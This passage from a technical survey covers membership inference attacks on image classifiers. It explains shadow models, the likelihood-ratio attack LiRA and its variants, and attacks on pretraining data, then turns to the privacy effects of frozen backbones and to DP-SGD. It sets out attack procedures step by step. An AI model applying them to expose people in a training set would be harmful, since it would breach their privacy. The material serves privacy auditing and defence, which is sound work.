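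With honest training too, a model can leak more without overfitting more. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained many networks on CIFAR-10. Some had identical gaps between training and test accuracy, yet one of these was 100 times as vulnerable as another to a stronger attack. Tan, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *Parameters or Privacy*, proved that vulnerability rises with the number of weights in a linear regression with more weights than examples. In the same model, adding a penalty on large weights, a standard remedy for overfitting, made the leakage worse.

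### Why a single threshold fails

A model's probabilities give an attacker more information than just whether its top answer is right. Training lowers the loss on the training images, so the attacker could guess that any image with a loss below some threshold was in the training set.

Carlini and colleagues tried this attack on a ResNet with 92% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. On an even mixture of members and non-members, the attack was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where the attacker should be most certain of membership, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Among the 1% with the highest loss, it correctly identified every image as a non-member.

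Judging membership by the loss alone fails because easy images, such as bees on flowers, have a low loss whether or not the model trained on them. A hard image, such as a bee on a windscreen, may have a higher loss even after training, although its loss would have been far higher without it. The attacker needs to know what the model would have predicted if the image had not been in the training set.

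### Shadow models

An attacker can estimate whether an image was in the training set by training their own models. Shokri and colleagues introduced shadow models, which imitate the target model but have training sets that the attacker knows. The attacker records each shadow model's probabilities for images inside and outside its training set, labels them "in" or "out", and trains a classifier to predict the label from the probabilities. The attacker then applies this classifier to the target model's probabilities for the image being tested.

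The method worked against commercial services whose algorithms Shokri and colleagues did not know. They had Google's and Amazon's services train models on 10,000 shopping records, and the attack's median precision was 94% against Google's model and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. The attack also worked on a model that Google's service trained on Texas hospital stays, with a precision above 70% for half of the 100 medical procedures the model could predict. Some of their other targets were unusually easy to attack. For example, the CIFAR-100 network with the largest training set had a test accuracy of only 20%, which indicates extreme overfitting.

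This attack learns one rule for each class, so it still applies the same rule to both bees. When Carlini and colleagues ran it against better-trained networks, it found only 0.3% of CIFAR-10 members at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

### The likelihood-ratio attack

Carlini and colleagues used shadow models to build a separate test for each image. Their likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, has four steps:

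1. Train many shadow models on random datasets similar to the target's, with the image in half of them.
2. Give the image to every shadow model, record the probability $p$ that each assigns to the correct class, and convert it to a score $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
3. Fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the image, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{in}}$, and another to the remaining scores, with $\mu_{\text{out}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{out}}$.
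4. Compute the target model's score for the image and compare how likely it is under the two distributions:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\ \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)}$$

A large $\Lambda$ suggests that the image was in the training set. Step 2 converts the probabilities because they cluster near 0 and 1, while the converted scores are close to normally distributed.

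The attacker can reuse the same shadow models for every image. Carlini and colleagues trained 256 models, each on half of a common pool, with the halves chosen so that every image was in exactly half of the training sets. One CIFAR-10 model took about six minutes to train, so all 256 took about a day of computing. An offline version of the attack, which needs less computing, uses only models that did not train on the image and measures how unusual the target model's score would be among their scores.

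At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA) identified 8.4% of the training images on CIFAR-10 and 27.6% on CIFAR-100. A simpler attack, which uses the same loss threshold for every image, found none on CIFAR-10. Setting a separate threshold for each image raised this to 1.7%. Converting the scores and fitting normal distributions to them raised it to 5.6%, and querying the model with mirrored and shifted copies of each image raised it to 8.4%.

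### How separation turns into detection

Suppose both distributions are normal with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and their means are $m$ standard deviations apart, so that $m = (\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}})/\sigma$. The ratio $\Lambda$ then rises steadily with the score, so the test amounts to a threshold on the score. To keep the false positive rate at a chosen level, the attacker sets the threshold at $\mu_{\text{out}} + \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The share of "in" scores above that threshold is

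$$\text{TPR} = 1 - \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-\text{FPR}) - m\big)$$

Tobaben and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for other bell-like distributions. They assumed enough images per class and an unlimited number of shadow models. When the scores are normally distributed, no other test that uses the same score finds more training images at the same false positive rate.

The last column gives the AUC for telling "in" scores from "out" scores, which here is $\Phi(m/\sqrt{2})$.

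| Separation $m$ | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 9% | 1.8% | 0.06% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 1.2% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 75% | 46% | 10% | 0.98 |
| 4 | 95% | 82% | 40% | 0.998 |

Suppose shadow models typically give the bee on a windscreen a probability of 0.91 if they trained on it and 0.15 if they didn't. The scores are about 2.3 and −1.7, so with a standard deviation of 1, $m$ is about 4 and the attack finds this image 95% of the time at a 1% false positive rate. If the probabilities for the bee on a flower are 0.99 and 0.98, $m$ is about 0.7 and the attack finds that image only about 5% of the time, even though the model is more confident about it.

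To test which images are easiest to identify as training data, Carlini and colleagues added 1,000 unusual ones to the CIFAR-10 training set. For each image, they compared the confidence scores of models trained with and without it. The two distributions of scores were close together for most ordinary CIFAR-10 images, further apart for ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and furthest apart for images with random labels. A patient whose scan looks unlike the others in the training set is probably easier to identify too.

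### Why averages hide the harm

Many early papers reported an attack's accuracy on an even mixture of members and non-members, or its AUC. Carlini and colleagues objected by comparing two attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but in a training set of 10,000 patients the first exposes ten people for certain, while the second can't reliably identify anyone.

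AUC has the same weakness, since more than half of its value typically comes from false positive rates above 50%, where no attacker could credibly claim that an image was in the training set. Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

Low rates matter even more when members are rare. If a share $\pi$ of the people under test were in the training set, the share of accusations that are correct, the precision, is

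$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

With $\pi = 1\%$ and $m = 2$, the precision is 27% at a false positive rate of 1%, 58% at 0.1% and 92% at 0.001%. At lower false positive rates, the attacker finds fewer members but can be much surer of them.

Even the true positive rate at a low false positive rate is an average over examples. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) cites an extreme case from *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024). At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the attack correctly identified one example as training data in 99.9% of the models trained on it, while the average across all examples was 4%.

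Estimating such a rate for every person takes a great many models, so researchers usually pool the scores of all images and apply one threshold to $\Lambda$. Jälkö and colleagues show that this gives different people different false positive rates. In the equal-variance case, an attacker who uses a threshold of 3 on $\log\Lambda$ wrongly identifies a non-member as a member 0.6% of the time if $m = 2$, but 0.02% if $m = 1$. The offline version of LiRA avoids this because its score is already a probability calculated separately for each image.

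They also found that the usual way of training shadow models exaggerates the danger. Each model trains on half of the same fixed pool, so the training sets are more similar than fresh samples would be, and the models' scores vary too little. If all the variation came from the choice of training images, the measured variance would be half the true one, which would inflate $m$ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. An image with $m = 2$ would then appear to have a detection rate of 69% at a 1% false positive rate instead of 37%. The real error is smaller because some of the variation comes from randomness in training, which sharing a pool doesn't affect.

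### When the attacker has to guess the training settings

A company may not disclose how it trained its classifier, so an attacker may have to guess. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA tolerates small mistakes in these guesses. Choosing the wrong optimiser hardly mattered, and attacking a ResNet-34 with ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 shadow models reduced the true positive rate only from 5% to 4%. Guessing the wrong data augmentation (the random changes to training images) weakened the attack most. Shadow models worked equally well when their training images did not overlap with the target's, provided that both sets came from the same distribution.

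*Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks* (Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues, 2025) studied pretrained networks adapted to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with 50 or 100 images per class. The attacker knew the architecture but not the learning rate or batch size. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, an attacker who tuned each shadow model for the best test accuracy, as the target's owner presumably did, found on average only a quarter as many members as LiRA with the true settings.

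A better approach is to choose settings that make the shadow models behave like the target. The attacker trains models with each candidate setting, runs the same images through them and the target, and fits a normal distribution to each set of losses. The attacker then keeps the setting whose distribution is closest to the target's. Pradhan and colleagues call this attack KL-LiRA, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence used to measure the distance. It did about as well as LiRA with the true settings, so keeping the settings secret gives almost no protection.

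KL-LiRA also requires training fewer models than tuning every shadow model does. Sixteen candidate settings were enough. With that many settings, 128 shadow models and 20 tuning trials for each dataset, KL-LiRA requires training 447 models, compared with 2,560 for tuning each shadow model for accuracy.

Not knowing the architecture is a much bigger obstacle. When the shadow models used a different architecture from the target, both attacks found about 93% fewer members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Carlini and colleagues saw much smaller drops, but their networks had closely related architectures and were trained from scratch. In transfer learning, a different architecture also means a different pretrained backbone, and different images may be difficult for it. An attacker could still try several backbones, since only a limited number are in common use.

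Most evaluations set the attacker's threshold using the target model's own scores for known members and non-members, which a real attacker wouldn't have. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it using 256 shadow models, aiming for a false positive rate of 0.001% on CIFAR-10. The table gives the results for three ways of training the target.

| Target model | Members found | Precision if 1% are members | Precision if 50% are members |
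|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training from scratch | 3.99% | 95% | 99.9% |
| With stronger measures against overfitting | 0.22% | 67% | 98% |
| With those measures and ImageNet pretraining | 0.08% | 49% | 91% |

False positive rates for the last two models averaged 0.033% and 0.017%, higher than intended, because thresholds from the shadow models did not transfer well. Precision also varied widely between target models. The 1% assumption fits an attacker who tests random members of the public, but 50% may be closer for one who already knows that a person was a patient at the hospital that trained the model.

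These networks had about 2,500 training images per class, so the results may understate the risk for small datasets. With 10 images per class, the generalisation gap alone guarantees a large advantage for the correctness test, although the test is not precise.

The accuracy gap was a poor guide to these differences. Standard training gave 99.9% training and 93.6% test accuracy, and the stronger measures against overfitting gave 98.8% and 94.1%. But the average test loss was 71 times the training loss with standard training and only 1.9 times with the stronger measures. Jebreel and Sánchez found that this ratio tracks LiRA's success closely, and a model's owner can compute it without running an attack.

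They also repeated the whole attack 12 times on CIFAR-10, changing only the random seeds. Together, the 12 runs flagged 4,833 images as members with high confidence, but only 367 of those were flagged in every run. The ranking of all images by vulnerability was more stable, with a rank correlation of about 0.83 between runs. A hospital auditing its own model could use LiRA to find the patients who are broadly most at risk, but a single run would miss some of them.

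## What freezing does to the leakage of training data

Even with the backbone frozen, fine-tuning on few images per class can expose most of the target dataset. Freezing a ResNet-50's backbone stops fine-tuning from adjusting 23.5 million weights to the details of single photographs, which ought to make it harder to work out which images someone used for training. An experiment from 2020 supports this, but results from stronger attacks don't. Freezing also preserves whatever the backbone retains of its pretraining images.

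### An early result in favour of freezing

Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, pretrained a small convolutional network, ResNet20, on the object photographs of Caltech-101, then fine-tuned every weight on one of three other datasets. To attack the fine-tuned network, they used one shadow model to train a single classifier that judged whether an image was a member from the probabilities for that image. The AUC was 0.954 on CIFAR-100, 0.994 on flowers and 0.998 on the faces of 83 public figures. On CIFAR-100 the attack flagged every member, but 22% of the images it flagged were not members.

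They repeated the attack while freezing the network's five blocks one after another, starting with the block nearest the image. The attack became steadily less successful as they froze more blocks, with the sharpest drop between four and five frozen blocks. Their explanation is that later layers hold more abstract features, so a model with those layers frozen memorises its training images less easily.

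The sharpest drop is uninformative because it comes from freezing all five blocks. According to the paper, this leaves no weights to update, so the new model is identical to the pretrained one. The target images can't have affected it, and any attack on it can only guess. Head-only training differs because it still fits a new head to the target images.

The pretraining was also weak. Caltech-101 has about 9,100 images, and Zou and colleagues pretrained on less than half of them. The network probably learned poor features, and a model that has to rely on them may fit its own training images badly. It would then leak less simply because it had learned less. Zou and colleagues report no accuracy for the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell how much usefulness was lost in exchange for the extra protection.

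Their measures were averages, which can hide large differences in how confidently an attacker can identify members. Using a different architecture, VGG16, for the shadow model lowered the AUC by at most about 0.03. Pradhan and colleagues later measured a far larger drop at a low false positive rate.

### A head alone can expose most of the training set

Tobaben and colleagues (2023) ran the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which tests each image against its own score distributions, on ResNet-50s adapted to CIFAR-100. They attacked models with a frozen backbone and models trained with FiLM, which also rescales and shifts some of the backbone's feature maps. The table gives the AUC and the share of training images that LiRA found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

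| Images per class | Members found, head only | Members found, FiLM | AUC, head only | AUC, FiLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82.2% | 52.5% | 0.992 | 0.981 |
| 25 | 53.9% | 44.9% | 0.959 | 0.930 |
| 50 | 41.0% | 22.7% | 0.913 | 0.854 |
| 100 | 24.1% | 7.7% | 0.845 | 0.777 |

The first row matches the running example, with 1,000 images in 100 classes. An attacker who tested all 1,000 members and 1,000 other images would correctly flag about 822 members and wrongly flag about one non-member. Even if only 1% of the tested images were members, 89% of the flagged images would be members.

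These figures are probably somewhat too high, because all the models for a given dataset size trained on samples from one fixed pool. Jälkö and colleagues showed that this set-up exaggerates the separation between members and non-members. The bias affects both columns, though, and FiLM leaked less at every size despite training 11,648 more weights. With 100 images per class, it exposed less than a third as many members.

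Tobaben and colleagues suggest that FiLM generalises better, so its training images stand out less. This is consistent with FiLM being 9 points more accurate on new images at 10 images per class.

Bai, Pradhan and colleagues (2025) compared eight attacks in *Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning*. They adapted a ResNet-50 to CIFAR-10 at four dataset sizes, using head-only training, FiLM and full fine-tuning. The strongest attacks did about equally well against all three methods, so they advise choosing a method for its accuracy rather than for privacy.

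An attack called Trajectory-MIA was an exception because it worked better against head-only models, although it was weaker and less stable than LiRA overall. It trains a copy of the target model to imitate its outputs and records how the copy's loss on an image changes during training.

Bai and colleagues' conclusion seems a little too general. They ran this comparison five times with one target model each, so they could have missed a moderate difference. They also used CIFAR-10, where freezing changes little because a ViT-B's frozen features do almost as well as fully fine-tuned ones. The 2023 results show a threefold difference between FiLM and head-only training on CIFAR-100. Neither study supports freezing the whole backbone as a privacy measure.

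Freezing can even reduce the computing needed for the attack. An attacker who knows which pretrained backbone the owner used can compute every image's features once and then fit shadow heads to the stored vectors, which takes far less computing than fine-tuning a whole network each time. Bai and colleagues found that LiRA gained little from more than 64 shadow models. Querying head-only models with flipped and shifted copies of each image, which helps against networks trained from scratch, made almost no difference. An owner can use the same shortcuts to audit a model before releasing it.

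### How far one image moves its own score

The results above look less contradictory if we ask how much a model's score for an image changes when that image joins the training set. For a head fitted by least squares, the answer is exact. Let $f_{\text{in}}(x)$ be the score for image $x$ from a head trained with it, $f_{\text{out}}(x)$ the score from a head trained on the same data without it, and $y$ the target value. Then

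$$f_{\text{in}}(x) - f_{\text{out}}(x) = h\,\big(y - f_{\text{out}}(x)\big)$$

The leverage $h$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much the fit at $x$ depends on $x$ itself. The bracketed term is the error the model would make on the image if the image had been left out of training.

If there are more images than weights per class, the training images' leverages add up to the number of weights per class, so with $d$ features and $n$ images the average leverage is $(d+1)/n$. If there are fewer images than weights and the head fits them perfectly, every leverage is 1, and training on an image moves its score all the way to its label.

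In the running example, a head on a frozen ResNet-50 has 2,049 weights per class and only 1,000 images to fit, so every image's leverage is already 1 and unfreezing the backbone can't raise it. Reducing the leakage without weakening the fit therefore requires reducing the error on unseen images, which a method that trains more weights can do if it adapts the features well. That would explain why FiLM leaked less.

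Freezing can reduce leakage when there are more images. With 10,000 images and 2,049 weights per class, the average leverage falls to about 0.2, while full fine-tuning has enough weights to keep it near 1. A standard ResNet-20 passes only 64 features to its head. If the network that Zou and colleagues used was similarly narrow, the average leverage could have been very low for a head trained on thousands of images. Their result and the later ones may therefore both be right, for very different ratios of images to features.

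In practice, heads are trained with cross-entropy for a finite time, so this calculation is only a guide. It also omits the random variation in the score, which determines whether an attacker can detect the shift.

### Why more images per class reduce leakage

In their 2024 paper on membership inference, Tobaben and colleagues include that variation by analysing a simpler classifier. Each class has a true mean feature vector $\mu$, and the feature vectors of its images scatter around $\mu$ with covariance $\Sigma$. The classifier averages the $S$ training vectors of each class and scores a new vector $x$ for a class by its inner product with that average.

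If $x$ was not in the training set, its score for its own class is an average of $S$ independent terms $\langle x, x_i\rangle$. The mean of the score is $\langle x, \mu\rangle$ and its variance is $x^\top \Sigma x / S$. If $x$ was in the training set, it takes the place of one of those $S$ images and contributes $\langle x, x\rangle/S$ instead of, on average, $\langle x, \mu\rangle/S$. The two means therefore differ by $\langle x, x-\mu\rangle / S$. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the separation $m$ that determines how well LiRA works:

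$$m = \frac{\langle x, x-\mu\rangle / S}{\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}\,/\sqrt{S}} = \frac{\kappa}{\sqrt{S}}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\langle x, x-\mu\rangle}{\sqrt{x^\top\Sigma x}}$$

The image's pull on its own score shrinks as $1/S$, but the random variation that hides it shrinks as $1/\sqrt{S}$. The separation therefore falls only as $1/\sqrt{S}$. (The standard deviation is slightly smaller when $x$ is in the training set, but the difference is negligible for large $S$.)

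When $m$ is small, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by about $m$ times the height of the normal curve at the attacker's threshold. For a fixed false positive rate this gives

$$\log(\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \approx -\tfrac{1}{2}\log S + \text{constant}$$

which is a power law. A hundred times as many images per class reduce the attacker's advantage to a tenth. The constant depends on $\kappa$, which is larger for images that differ more from the rest of their class. The bee on a windscreen would typically have a larger $\kappa$ than a bee on a flower.

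For an image with $\kappa = 10$, the formula gives these detection rates:

| Images per class | Separation $m$ | TPR at 10% FPR | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.16 | 97% | 53% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 39% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.32 | 17% | 0.28% |
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 12% | 0.14% |

The power law holds only for smaller $m$ at lower false positive rates. At 0.1%, the advantage in the table still falls by a factor of 4.5 between the last two rows, not the predicted 3.2. We therefore expect measured slopes to be steeper than $-\tfrac12$ at low false positive rates.

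Tobaben and colleagues tested the law with LiRA and 256 shadow models on ViT-B networks with frozen backbones. They fitted one equation to all their datasets, predicting the log of the advantage from the logs of the number of images per class and the number of classes. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it explained 93% of the variation ($R^2 = 0.930$). The slope for images per class was close to $-\tfrac12$ at the higher false positive rates. The dataset sizes they give for reaching various levels of protection imply slopes of about $-0.51$ at a false positive rate of 10%, $-0.55$ at 1% and $-0.63$ at 0.1%, which is the expected pattern.

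The equation also predicted the leakage of models it had not been fitted to, with an $R^2$ of 0.79 for heads on ResNet-50 features and good results for ResNet-50s trained with FiLM. It underestimated the leakage of the networks that Carlini and colleagues had trained from scratch. This could be because those networks learned all their weights from the sensitive images, or because the attack on them also used altered copies of each image.

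Leakage rose with the number of classes, though less clearly, and the class-mean classifier doesn't predict this trend. The choice of datasets is a more serious limit, because Tobaben and colleagues included only tasks on which the adapted model reached more than 80% test accuracy. The fit therefore provides little evidence about tasks such as reading house numbers, where frozen features work badly and the error on unseen images stays large.

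### The images that stay exposed

Because an average can fall while a few people remain easy to identify, Tobaben and colleagues measured each image's exposure separately on PatchCamelyon, a large two-class set of tissue images, at a false positive rate of 10%. The upper quantiles of exposure fell with slopes between $-0.48$ and $-0.57$, close to the theoretical $-\tfrac12$, but the slope for the most exposed image was only $-0.27$. Halving the attacker's advantage would take about four times as many images per class at the theoretical slope, and about 13 times as many at $-0.27$.

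One possible reason comes from the class-mean classifier, where detection stays near 100% until $m = \kappa/\sqrt{S}$ falls to a few standard deviations and follows the power law only after that. For an image with $\kappa = 100$, $m$ is still 3 at about 1,100 images per class and reaches 1 only at 10,000. The maximum should therefore fall slowly at first and faster later, and the measured slope did steepen to $-0.35$ beyond about 33,000 images per class.

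Ordinary heads may also give unusual images more influence than the class-mean classifier does. The class-mean classifier weights each image equally, at $1/S$, whereas cross-entropy training gives the largest gradients to the images the model fits worst.

To judge how much protection a large dataset provides, Tobaben and colleagues compared it with differential privacy, a guarantee that any one example changes the distribution of trained models only a little. A privacy budget $\varepsilon$, with a small allowance $\delta$ for failure, implies for every image and every attack that

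$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, an attacker with a false positive rate of 0.1% can find at most 0.27% of the members. For a two-class problem, the table gives the number of images per class at which the fitted equations predict that LiRA would do no better than these limits.

| Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Average, 10% FPR | Average, 1% FPR | Average, 0.1% FPR | Most exposed image, 10% FPR |
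|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5,400 | 69,000 | 320,000 | 5.5 billion |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 16,000 | 88,000 | 260 million |
| 0.75 | 360 | 5,900 | 38,000 | 35 million |
| 1 | 160 | 2,700 | 19,000 | 7 million |

Matching a budget of 1 for the average image takes 19,000 images per class at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For the most exposed image, it takes 7 million per class, even at the much less demanding rate of 10%. Few private datasets have 7 million images per class, which is 700,000 times as many as in the 10-shot example.

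The last column extrapolates far beyond the tens of thousands of images per class in the experiments, so its figures are only order-of-magnitude estimates. If the slope of $-0.35$ held from about 33,000 images onwards, the 7 million figure would fall to roughly 2 million.

Tobaben and colleagues also stress that matching the limit for one attack does not formally guarantee privacy. A model trained with differential privacy at the same budget would be far less vulnerable in practice, because its guarantee has to cover much stronger attackers.

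### An attacker who knows the other images

The power law holds only if the attacker doesn't know the rest of the training set. In the class-mean classifier, the score varies only because the other $S-1$ images vary. An attacker who had all of them could compute the exact score with and without $x$ and check which value the model returns. The two values differ by about $1/S$, which is easy to detect for any dataset size if the model reports its scores precisely.

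Bai and colleagues tested an attack of this kind, the Inverse Hessian Attack, which requires the model's weights and every training record except the one being tested. On PatchCamelyon, LiRA became weaker as the dataset grew, but the Inverse Hessian Attack became substantially more effective on the largest datasets. Its results also fluctuated with dataset size, so its effectiveness doesn't simply rise as the dataset grows.

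Few outsiders would have that much information. A hospital employee who assembled most of a dataset might, and so might someone who knows that a company added a single customer's photographs to a public collection. Differential privacy limits what these attackers can learn because its guarantee holds even against someone who knows all the other examples. Using a larger dataset or freezing the backbone doesn't protect against them.

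### Traces of the pretraining data

Adapting a pretrained network also passes on information about the images it was pretrained on. Head-only training leaves the backbone weights unchanged, so the new model keeps any information they hold about individual images. An attacker can reach that information only through the new head, which outputs probabilities for different classes from those used in pretraining.

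Zou and colleagues ran a membership inference attack on a pretrained network and got an AUC of 0.906 for Caltech-101 images. After they fine-tuned the whole network on a new dataset, an attack that used the fine-tuned model to identify pretraining images had an AUC between 0.495 and 0.528, about the same as guessing. They concluded that a fine-tuned model doesn't leak membership in the pretraining dataset.

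Liew and Takahashi (2020), in *FaceLeaks*, got a different result for face recognition. They froze a network that had been pretrained to tell apart 8,631 people and turned each face into 512 features, then built two kinds of service on top. One returned the distance between the features of two faces, and the other recognised 20 new people from 10 images each. Existing attacks, which use each image by itself, did not reveal whose faces were in the pretraining dataset. Attacks that used aggregate information reached an AUC of up to 0.71.

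An AUC of 0.71 is modest, but even weak evidence can matter for face recognition, because companies have collected photographs for these systems without consent. Liew and Takahashi suggest that people could use these attacks to check whether a company had used their pictures.

The strongest evidence comes from *TMI! Finetuned Models Leak Private Information from their Pretraining Data* (Abascal, Wu and colleagues, 2023). LiRA normally uses the model's confidence in the correct class, but a fine-tuned model may have no output for a pretraining image's class. Abascal and colleagues noticed that the image can still affect the other outputs. When the pretraining dataset contained a particular picture of a dugong, a sea mammal, models later adapted to Caltech-101 gave that picture higher probabilities for "elephant" and "platypus", while the probability for "scissors" hardly changed.

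Their attack, TMI, uses this pattern. The attacker pretrains many shadow networks, each on a random half of the pretraining data, and adapts them all to the new task. For each image under test, the attacker trains a small classifier on all the new-class probabilities from 64 models that had seen the image in pretraining and 64 that had not. Running eight altered copies of the image through each model gives 1,024 training examples. The attacker then applies the classifier to the target model's probabilities.

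Abascal and colleagues pretrained a network on half of CIFAR-100, froze the backbone and trained a new head to sort images into CIFAR-100's broader categories. TMI reached an AUC of 0.78, compared with 0.83 for LiRA with direct access to the pretrained network. TMI found 5.7% of the pretraining members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and 16.1% at a rate of 1%. The new head therefore did little to reduce leakage from the pretrained network.

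This case favoured the attacker because the new task used the same kind of photographs with coarser labels. The pretraining datasets were also small (half of CIFAR-100 has about 250 training images per class), and a backbone pretrained on a much larger collection may expose each image less. The paper does report leakage when pretraining did little to help with the new task.

The contrast with Zou and colleagues probably comes partly from their attack, which applied one rule to all images. One rule can't capture a pattern in which a dugong raises "elephant" and another image raises something else. Zou and colleagues also updated every layer, which may have erased some of the traces. Their experiment can't separate these explanations.

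Abascal and colleagues also analysed a simple problem in which the amount of reuse is explicit. Suppose someone has a large dataset with average $\bar x$ and a small one with average $\bar y$, and wants to estimate the mean of the population behind the small one. They publish

$$\hat\mu = \alpha\,\bar x + (1-\alpha)\,\bar y$$

where $\alpha$ is the weight on the large dataset. An attacker tests whether a record was in the large dataset by measuring how strongly it correlates with the published estimate. With $\alpha = 0$ the estimate contains nothing about the large dataset, and a larger $\alpha$ makes members easier to detect.

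The best $\alpha$ for accuracy depends on how similar the two populations are. In a 12,000-dimensional example, the best value was 0.77 when the population means were 5 units apart, and the attack's AUC was 0.96. When the means were 10 units apart, the best value was 0.51 and the AUC was 0.78. If deep networks behave similarly, pretraining data is most exposed when the new task is close to the old one, which is also when frozen features tend to work best.

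This adds little risk for a public backbone, because an attacker can download the original network and test it directly. It matters more when the pretrained network is private. Abascal and colleagues give the example of a company that pretrains a network on its own data and lets customers adapt it through an online service, without giving them the weights. Each customer's model may leak whether a particular example was in the company's dataset, which the customer has never seen.

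Protecting only the fine-tuning step doesn't solve this problem. Abascal and colleagues found leakage from pretraining data even when they fine-tuned with differential privacy, which protects the target images. They also point out that the privacy guarantee may fail for a person whose record is in both datasets, because the pretrained weights already depend on that record.

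## Freezing layers when training with differential privacy

Freezing the backbone does not reliably hide the target dataset from an attacker, but differential privacy does, because it limits how much any one image can change the model. It also adds random noise to every weight that training updates, which lowers accuracy and gives a reason to freeze layers apart from reducing overfitting.

### What the guarantee rules out

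A randomised training algorithm $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example, and any set $Y$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(D) \in Y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in Y] + \delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean stronger privacy. The earlier limit on membership inference, $\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta$, is the case where $Y$ is the set of models for which an attacker would call an image a member.

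The guarantee also limits overfitting. Let $Y$ be the set of models that misclassify an image, and let $D'$ contain that image while $D$ doesn't. Averaging over the training images gives

$$\text{training error} \ge e^{-\varepsilon}\,(\text{test error} - \delta)$$

A model trained with $\varepsilon = 1$ that gets 40% of new images wrong must on average get at least 15% of its own training images wrong. The non-private ResNet-50 with 10 images per class had about 40% test error and almost no training error, so no training method with $\varepsilon = 1$ could reliably produce such a model.

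At $\varepsilon = 8$ the minimum training error falls to about 0.01%, and the limit on the true positive rate exceeds 100% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. These inequalities rule out almost nothing, although real attacks usually succeed much less often than the limits allow. According to *Differential privacy representation geometry for medical image analysis* (2026), medical imaging studies commonly treat any $\varepsilon$ below 10 as private.

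### Private gradient descent

The standard algorithm is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a random batch by including each training image independently with a fixed probability.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss separately for each image in the batch.
3. Shorten every gradient longer than a chosen bound $C$ to length $C$, which is called clipping.
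4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum.
5. Divide by the expected batch size and update the weights as usual.

After clipping, one image can move the sum by at most $C$, and the noise hides a shift of that size. Clipping most affects images that the model fits badly, such as the bee on a windscreen, because they have the longest gradients.

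Every step uses up some privacy. In the simplest accounting, the $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ values of all the steps add up, but programs called privacy accountants can prove much smaller totals. The owner usually fixes $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the number of steps, and the accountant calculates the noise level $\sigma$. Further computation on the finished weights uses no more privacy, so the owner can publish the model.

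Batch normalisation doesn't work with this method because it mixes information across the batch, so nobody can bound the effect of one image (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026, *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification*). Private models typically use group normalisation instead.

### Why training fewer weights should help

The noise has one entry for each trainable weight, so for $p$ weights its length is about $\sigma C\sqrt{p}$. In the running example, $\sqrt{p}$ is about 453 for the head and 4,870 for the whole ResNet-50, so the noise is about 11 times longer with full fine-tuning than with head-only training. With 10 classes instead of 100, the head is a tenth as large, and the ratio rises to about 34.

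The signal doesn't grow to match the noise. Even if every step used all 1,000 images and all their clipped gradients pointed the same way, their sum would be at most $1{,}000\,C$ long. With $\sigma = 1$, the noise under full fine-tuning would be nearly five times as long.

Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, split the expected squared error of the noisy gradient sum into two parts:

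$$C^2\sigma^2 p \;+\; \Big\lVert \sum_{i\,:\,\lVert g_i\rVert > C} \frac{\lVert g_i\rVert - C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\, g_i \Big\rVert^2$$

The first part comes from the noise and is 116 times larger for the whole network than for the head. The second is what clipping removes. Raising $C$ increases the first part and reduces the second, so the best $C$ balances the two. They also proved that a smaller total error gives a better guarantee on how much each step lowers the loss.

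They ran a small test of the size effect by adapting a small vision transformer to SUN397 with LoRA adapters of different ranks (a higher rank means more trainable weights). At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, accuracy was 41.1% with rank 1 and 38.0% with rank 16. At $\varepsilon = 8$, the two accuracies were almost equal, at 65.1% and 64.8%.

### Why size may matter less than it seems

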